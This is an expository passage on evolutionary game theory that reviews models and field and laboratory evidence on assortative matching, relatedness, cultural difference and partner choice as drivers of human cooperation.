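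The game that Skyrms used to discuss clones shows what can go wrong for simple preferences. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 1. Selfish players always defect, so two of them earn only 2 each. Players who care only about the pair's total will cooperate with a selfish partner, because a mixed pair has the highest total, 8, no matter which player gets the 7. They can therefore end up with 1 while the selfish partner gets 7.

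If everyone can see everyone's preferences, two kinds of preference do at least as well as any rival. Wang and Wu call the first kind "morally constrained selfish". Players with these preferences want first the highest total for their pair, then the most for themselves. In this game two of them can toss a coin for the defector's role and expect 4 each, so neither will accept a partner who always takes the 7. "Parochial efficient" players want the highest total when they play with their own type and get no satisfaction from playing with any other. They pair up with each other and also earn 4 on average.

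Only parochial efficient preferences keep this advantage when types are hidden. Players then see public labels and know which types are likely to be behind each label. A morally constrained selfish player who proposes a coin toss may get a selfish partner who agrees and then defects whatever the coin shows. Half the time both would defect, for a total of 4 instead of 8. The morally constrained player dislikes that outcome more than a small share of 8, so may stay in the bad match. A parochial efficient player loses nothing by getting the wrong partner, because a match with any other type is worth nothing to them.

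Wang and Wu prove that in every stable outcome of this kind, players pair only with others who have the same label, and pairs play efficiently under every label that might include parochial efficient players. Parochial efficient players therefore earn at least as much on average as any competing type, whatever their share of the population. In the running prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate with each other and earn 3, while selfish players earn 1 from one another.

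Parochial efficient players differ from homo moralis in what they count as right. In the clone game, partners who each asked only what would happen if both did the same thing would cooperate two thirds of the time and earn 3.33 on average. Parochial efficient partners can take different roles and earn 4 on average. They also rank their aims instead of weighing them. Wang and Wu found that every weighted mixture of selfishness and efficiency does worse than a rival in at least one game.

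The model assumes that finding a partner takes no effort, and it describes which outcomes are stable but not how a population reaches them. Even a rare type can find its own kind when the population is very large and search is effortless. If players could look at only a few candidates, as in the earlier search model, rare parochial players would seldom find one another.

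## What experiments and field measurements show

The thresholds in the models are fairly high. Fair players can enter a mix of greedy and modest ones when the index of assortativity, α, is above 1/6. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, cooperators can enter when α is above 1/3, and in the stag hunt, long-run selection switches from hare to stag at 1/2. Nobody can observe α directly for a whole society, but researchers have measured related quantities, including genetic relatedness, cultural differences between groups, and the similarity of people linked in a network. Nearly all the estimates for people are below 1/3, and many are below 1/6.

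### Relatives and cultural groups

Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, compiled family trees for the Agta, who live by foraging and some farm work in the northern Philippines. Among 271 adults in 15 camps, average relatedness to the other adults in camp was 0.074. The average across 34 hunter-gatherer populations is 0.080, compared with 0.34 for groups of meerkats and 0.46 for Damaraland mole-rats. Agta adults' average relatedness to the whole local population was 0.010. Only relatedness above that background counts as assortment, so the Agta figure corresponds to an α of about 0.065.

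At that value, indiscriminate help among campmates can be sustained only if they gain about 15 times what the helper loses. Helping only kin is much easier to sustain, but about three quarters of the pairs of adults in a camp are not genetic kin. The value is consistent with the 0.07 that let rare punishers spread in Boyd and colleagues' model of coordinated punishment. The average camp had 18 adults, the same as the group size in that model.

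Counting relatives by marriage raises the estimated relatedness among campmates, because someone who helps a sister's husband may help to raise nieces and nephews. Dyble and colleagues estimate that, with these ties included, a random campmate's future children would be 15 per cent as closely related to an adult as the adult's own. They consider this arguably the best measure of what people gain by helping campmates. Even so, for this relatedness to favour helping, the help would have to be worth about 6.5 times what the helper gives up.

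Cultural differences between groups can be much larger than genetic ones, because migrants bring their genes with them but may adopt the customs of their new group. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used answers to the World Values Survey to calculate cultural F_ST, the share of cultural variation that lies between groups, for neighbouring countries. It was about ten times as large as genetic F_ST.

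Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, asked 759 people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya about 49 social norms. F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between two clans or territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between two different peoples.

These values overstate α if people also meet outsiders. If people in the most different pair of groups had 30 per cent of their meetings with random members of the two groups combined, α would be 0.7 × 0.215, or about 0.15, which is less than 1/6. These figures are also averages over many norms, so α could be higher or lower for a particular norm. Not every group boundary is a cultural one, since in survey answers only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in norms is between ethnic groups.

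Handley and Mathew also gave people 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger. The predicted chance that a respondent would endorse cooperating nearly halved when F_ST between the two characters' groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15. They take this as evidence that competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation. Distance between groups had no significant effect, but it was so closely correlated with F_ST (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate.

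In one exception, the Rendille endorsed cooperating with the Samburu, a larger people on whose friendship they depend, more often than with another Rendille clan. Beheim and Bell argue that cultural difference should go with hostility only in some kinds of interaction. Where groups gain from trading with each other, it could go with generosity towards outsiders.

### Whether cooperators live with cooperators

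Relatedness and shared norms are indirect evidence about whom cooperators meet. Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers*, measured cooperation directly among 205 Hadza adults in 17 camps in Tanzania. Each person decided how many of their honey sticks to give to a common pot, and the average was slightly more than half. They also named the people they would like to live with next, and chose who in their camp should receive three more sticks as gifts.

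For every extra stick a person put into the pot, each preferred campmate put in 0.13 more sticks and each gift partner 0.21 more. These figures are rough estimates of α, the correlation between partners' behaviour, if people deal mainly with the partners they named. The 95 per cent confidence interval for gift partners is 0.10 to 0.32, which includes 1/6 but not 1/3.

| Measure | Estimate | Benefit needed per unit of cost if α were this large |
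|---|---|---|
| Agta campmates, genetic relatedness | 0.074 | 14 |
| Average of 34 hunter-gatherer populations, genetic relatedness | 0.080 | 13 |
| Clans and sections in northern Kenya, cultural F_ST | 0.002–0.058 | 500–17 |
| Peoples in northern Kenya, cultural F_ST | 0.087–0.215 | 11–5 |
| Hadza preferred campmates, similarity in giving | 0.13 | 8 |
| Hadza gift partners, similarity in giving | 0.21 | 5 |

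The last column applies Hamilton's rule, assuming additive costs and benefits. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, where the benefit is three times the cost, would fail the rule at every value in the table.

Apicella and colleagues also found that giving differed more between camps than it would if donations were shuffled at random. This could be because generous people seek each other out, or because people become more generous when those around them are. Generous people did not attract more ties, so the Hadza do not all simply prefer them.

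Later data favour the second process. Smith, Larroucau and colleagues, in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, followed 383 Hadza in 56 camps and ran the game in four different years between 2010 and 2016. Camps differed in how much people gave in every year, although people moved often. There was little sign that the same individuals stayed generous from year to year, or that two people who gave similar amounts were more likely to live together later. The best predictor of what someone gave was the average their campmates gave that year.

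A measured α has to be interpreted differently if people adopt the custom of whichever camp they join. Suppose everyone in half the camps gives and nobody in the other half does. Then α is 1, and givers earn more than non-givers. But everyone is using the same strategy of doing what their campmates do, so the difference in earnings is between camps, and there are no lasting types of people for selection to act on. Selection could still act on the camps' customs if people copy or join the more successful camps.

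In *A Friend in Need is a Friend Indeed*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2018) found no assortment by cooperativeness among the Agta. They gave each of 290 people in 18 camps up to ten tokens, each worth a meal's rice, to keep or give to campmates shown in photographs. People were more likely to give to campmates who had kept more. They also favoured kin, people who gave to them, and people in need. Keeping rice may be a poor sign of selfishness, because earlier work had found that Agta in less need gave more. Giving to people who keep their rice looks like negative assortment in a single game, but it may be part of a long exchange in which the needy repay when their luck changes.

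### Sorting players by what they did

In the laboratory, researchers can decide who meets whom. Yang and Yue (2019), in *Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies*, assigned 210 students in Taiwan to 15 groups of 14. Two cooperators earned 8 each, two defectors earned 3 each, and in a mixed pair the defector earned 12 and the cooperator 1. With these payoffs and constant assortativity α, cooperators can increase when rare if α is above 2/7, and full cooperation is stable if α is above 4/9.

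Each group played 25 rounds under one of three arrangements. In the first, partners were random. In the second, a computer scored players on their last five choices, giving recent ones more weight, and paired players with neighbouring ranks. Players knew the rule but not their partner's score. The third arrangement added two computer players who always cooperated. Players knew that these two would never change their action, but not which action it was.

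| Arrangement | Cooperation in each of the five groups, rounds 6–23 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 14%, 18%, 21%, 22%, 26% | 20% |
| Partners with similar records | 8%, 14%, 33%, 41%, 41% | 27% |
| Similar records, plus two programmed cooperators | 38%, 42%, 49%, 57%, 62% | 49% |

Pairing by record alone did not raise cooperation significantly, but it made results vary more between groups. Three groups did better than every randomly matched group, and two did worse than all of them. An earlier experiment that Yang and Yue describe also had mixed results, with some groups falling into near-universal defection faster than groups with random partners.

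A calculation that assumes players never change their behaviour shows why a group could move towards either cooperation or defection. One cooperator among 13 defectors ranks first but is paired with a defector, and earns 1 while the defectors average 3.69. Two cooperators rank first and second, so they meet each other and earn 8 each. One defector among 13 cooperators ranks last but is still paired with a cooperator, and earns 12. Two defectors meet each other and earn 3 each. The pairing rule therefore does little for a lone cooperator and does not punish a lone defector, although α is 5/7 when half the group cooperates.

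With programmed players in the group, a lone human cooperator can be matched with another cooperator. When three cooperators are at the top of the ranking and ties are broken at random, the human meets a programmed cooperator two thirds of the time and earns an average of 5.67, compared with 3.69 for the defectors. Yang and Yue therefore see programmed players as a way to move a group past the tipping point.

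Yang and Yue's design does not isolate how much of the gain in cooperation came from the pairing rule, because they never combined programmed cooperators with random partners. Some people may simply have responded to meeting more cooperation. Yang and Yue also suggest that some players cooperated to get away from computer players they mistook for permanent defectors. The pairing rule clearly did sort people, producing far fewer pairs of a cooperator and a defector than chance would. People who cooperated more earned more under the rule but less with random partners.

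In public goods experiments, Anna Gunnthorsdottir and co-authors ranked players by contribution and grouped them accordingly. These players reliably reached the equilibrium in which nearly everyone contributes. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues trained 50 learning agents in five-player games, grouping them either at random or by recent cooperativeness. They then developed another method because agents in such games cannot normally observe honest signals of cooperativeness.

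### Fixed neighbours

Most experiments have not found the clusters of cooperators that theory predicts when people have fixed neighbours. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the choices of 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. In 15 groups people kept the same neighbours, and in 10 they got new ones after every round. Cooperation was substantially lower than models of fixed neighbours predict.

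Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, varied the shape of the network instead. Twenty-four people played a public goods game with their neighbours on one of five networks, which ranged from separate, tightly knit groups to a random network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. The shape had no significant effect on average contributions. When Suri and Watts added programmed players that gave everything or nothing, people cut their contributions next to low contributors about as readily as they raised them next to high ones.

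That symmetry could explain why the network's shape had so little effect. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and moves a fixed part of the way towards their average, the overall average stays the same whatever the pattern of links. Clustering can protect generous people from stingy ones, but it also keeps stingy people from meeting anyone who might change their behaviour.

Letting people move did not help cooperation either. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) had people play a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with empty places they could move into (*Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*). Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating defectors. In the model of a row of players, cooperators at the edge keep cooperating because they can see how well the cooperators behind them do. Real players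 seem to care more about how their own neighbours treat them.

The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists this habit of cooperating according to how many others cooperate, regardless of payoffs, as one possible reason for the gap between theory and experiment. Another is that cooperating brought too little benefit for its cost. In 2014, David Rand and co-authors tested this second explanation by varying both the benefit and the number of neighbours. On fixed networks, cooperation stayed high when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, as Ohtsuki's rule predicts. It declined when the ratio did not exceed that number or when they reshuffled the neighbours. The rule therefore seems to predict roughly where cooperation lasts, even though people do not follow the copying process from which Ohtsuki and co-authors derived it.

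### Partners that people choose

Letting people change partners has had a larger effect. In 2011 Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis recruited 785 people online and put them in networks of about 20. Cooperating cost 50 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100. Cooperation declined over time if the neighbours were fixed, if the experimenters reshuffled them every round, or if people could reconsider only a tenth of the possible links in each round. When they could reconsider three tenths, cooperation stayed high. People tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators.

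Choosing partners brings cooperators together, as in the models of leaving, and gives everybody a reason to cooperate, because defectors lose their partners. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports evidence of the second effect. In relatively fixed networks, both cooperation and selfishness spread from neighbour to neighbour. In networks where people had more control over their links, selfishness still spread, but people were fairly likely to switch to cooperating whatever their neighbours did, probably because they wanted to attract new partners.

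According to *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, existing results fit two explanations of why people cooperate when they can choose partners. People may be egoists who cooperate only to keep profitable partners, or generous people may attract and keep each other. Once partner choice ends, cooperation should disappear if the first explanation is right, but some should remain if the second is.

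Partner choice also depends on information. *Know Thy Neighbor*, an experiment on networks with changeable links, found that cooperation can suffer when information about other players is costly. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (2026) reports that the time players take to make a choice is associated with whether they later cooperate and how they change their links.

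### Coordination

Fewer experiments compare meeting patterns in coordination games, where the theory is about which convention a group reaches. Claudia Keser, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Siegfried Berninghaus reported in 1998 that people who always played with the same two partners tended to settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people who sat around a circle and played with the neighbour on either side tended to settle on the risk-dominant one. Everyone had two fixed partners, so the difference comes from whether the partners also played with each other. The result for the circle agrees with Ellison's prediction for neighbours who choose best replies.

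In a weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, and effort in large groups usually falls to a low level. In 2016 Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel reported that groups reached the most efficient equilibrium, whatever their size, if members could choose whom to interact with. Total earnings were 40 to 60 per cent higher than without choice. In the first rounds, high-effort players excluded low-effort players, who then raised their effort.

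### Selection or response

In the models, cooperators do well because of whom they meet, and cooperation spreads because successful strategies multiply or others copy them. In most of these experiments, participants know that cooperating also changes whom they will meet or how their partners will behave. A selfish person who understands Yang and Yue's pairing rule may cooperate now to get a better partner in the next round.

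This reason to cooperate disappears near the end of a game, and Yang and Yue left out the last two rounds because behaviour changed there. Many players also changed long before the end. In the groups with programmed cooperators, people who had defected in all of the first five rounds went on to cooperate about 40 per cent of the time. In a group with no births, deaths or newcomers, the amount of cooperation can change only if people change their behaviour. They may be copying others who earn more, as in the replicator dynamics, but they may also be returning a favour, expecting one, or learning what their partners are like.

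The same problem affects the comparison with the thresholds. When people return cooperation, a group can sustain it at a lower α than models with fixed types require, because defectors lose the cooperation of the partners they meet. Expectations can also reduce cooperation, as when a player who expects defection defects first. The rate of cooperation in an assorted group is therefore weak evidence of whether α is above or below the threshold.

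An experiment closer to the models would pair people by behaviour without telling them, and show them only what others chose and earned. With Yang and Yue's payoffs, cooperation should then spread from a low share if α is above 2/7 and die out if α is below that. If cooperation rose just as much when α was 0.1, selection through assortment could not explain the rise.
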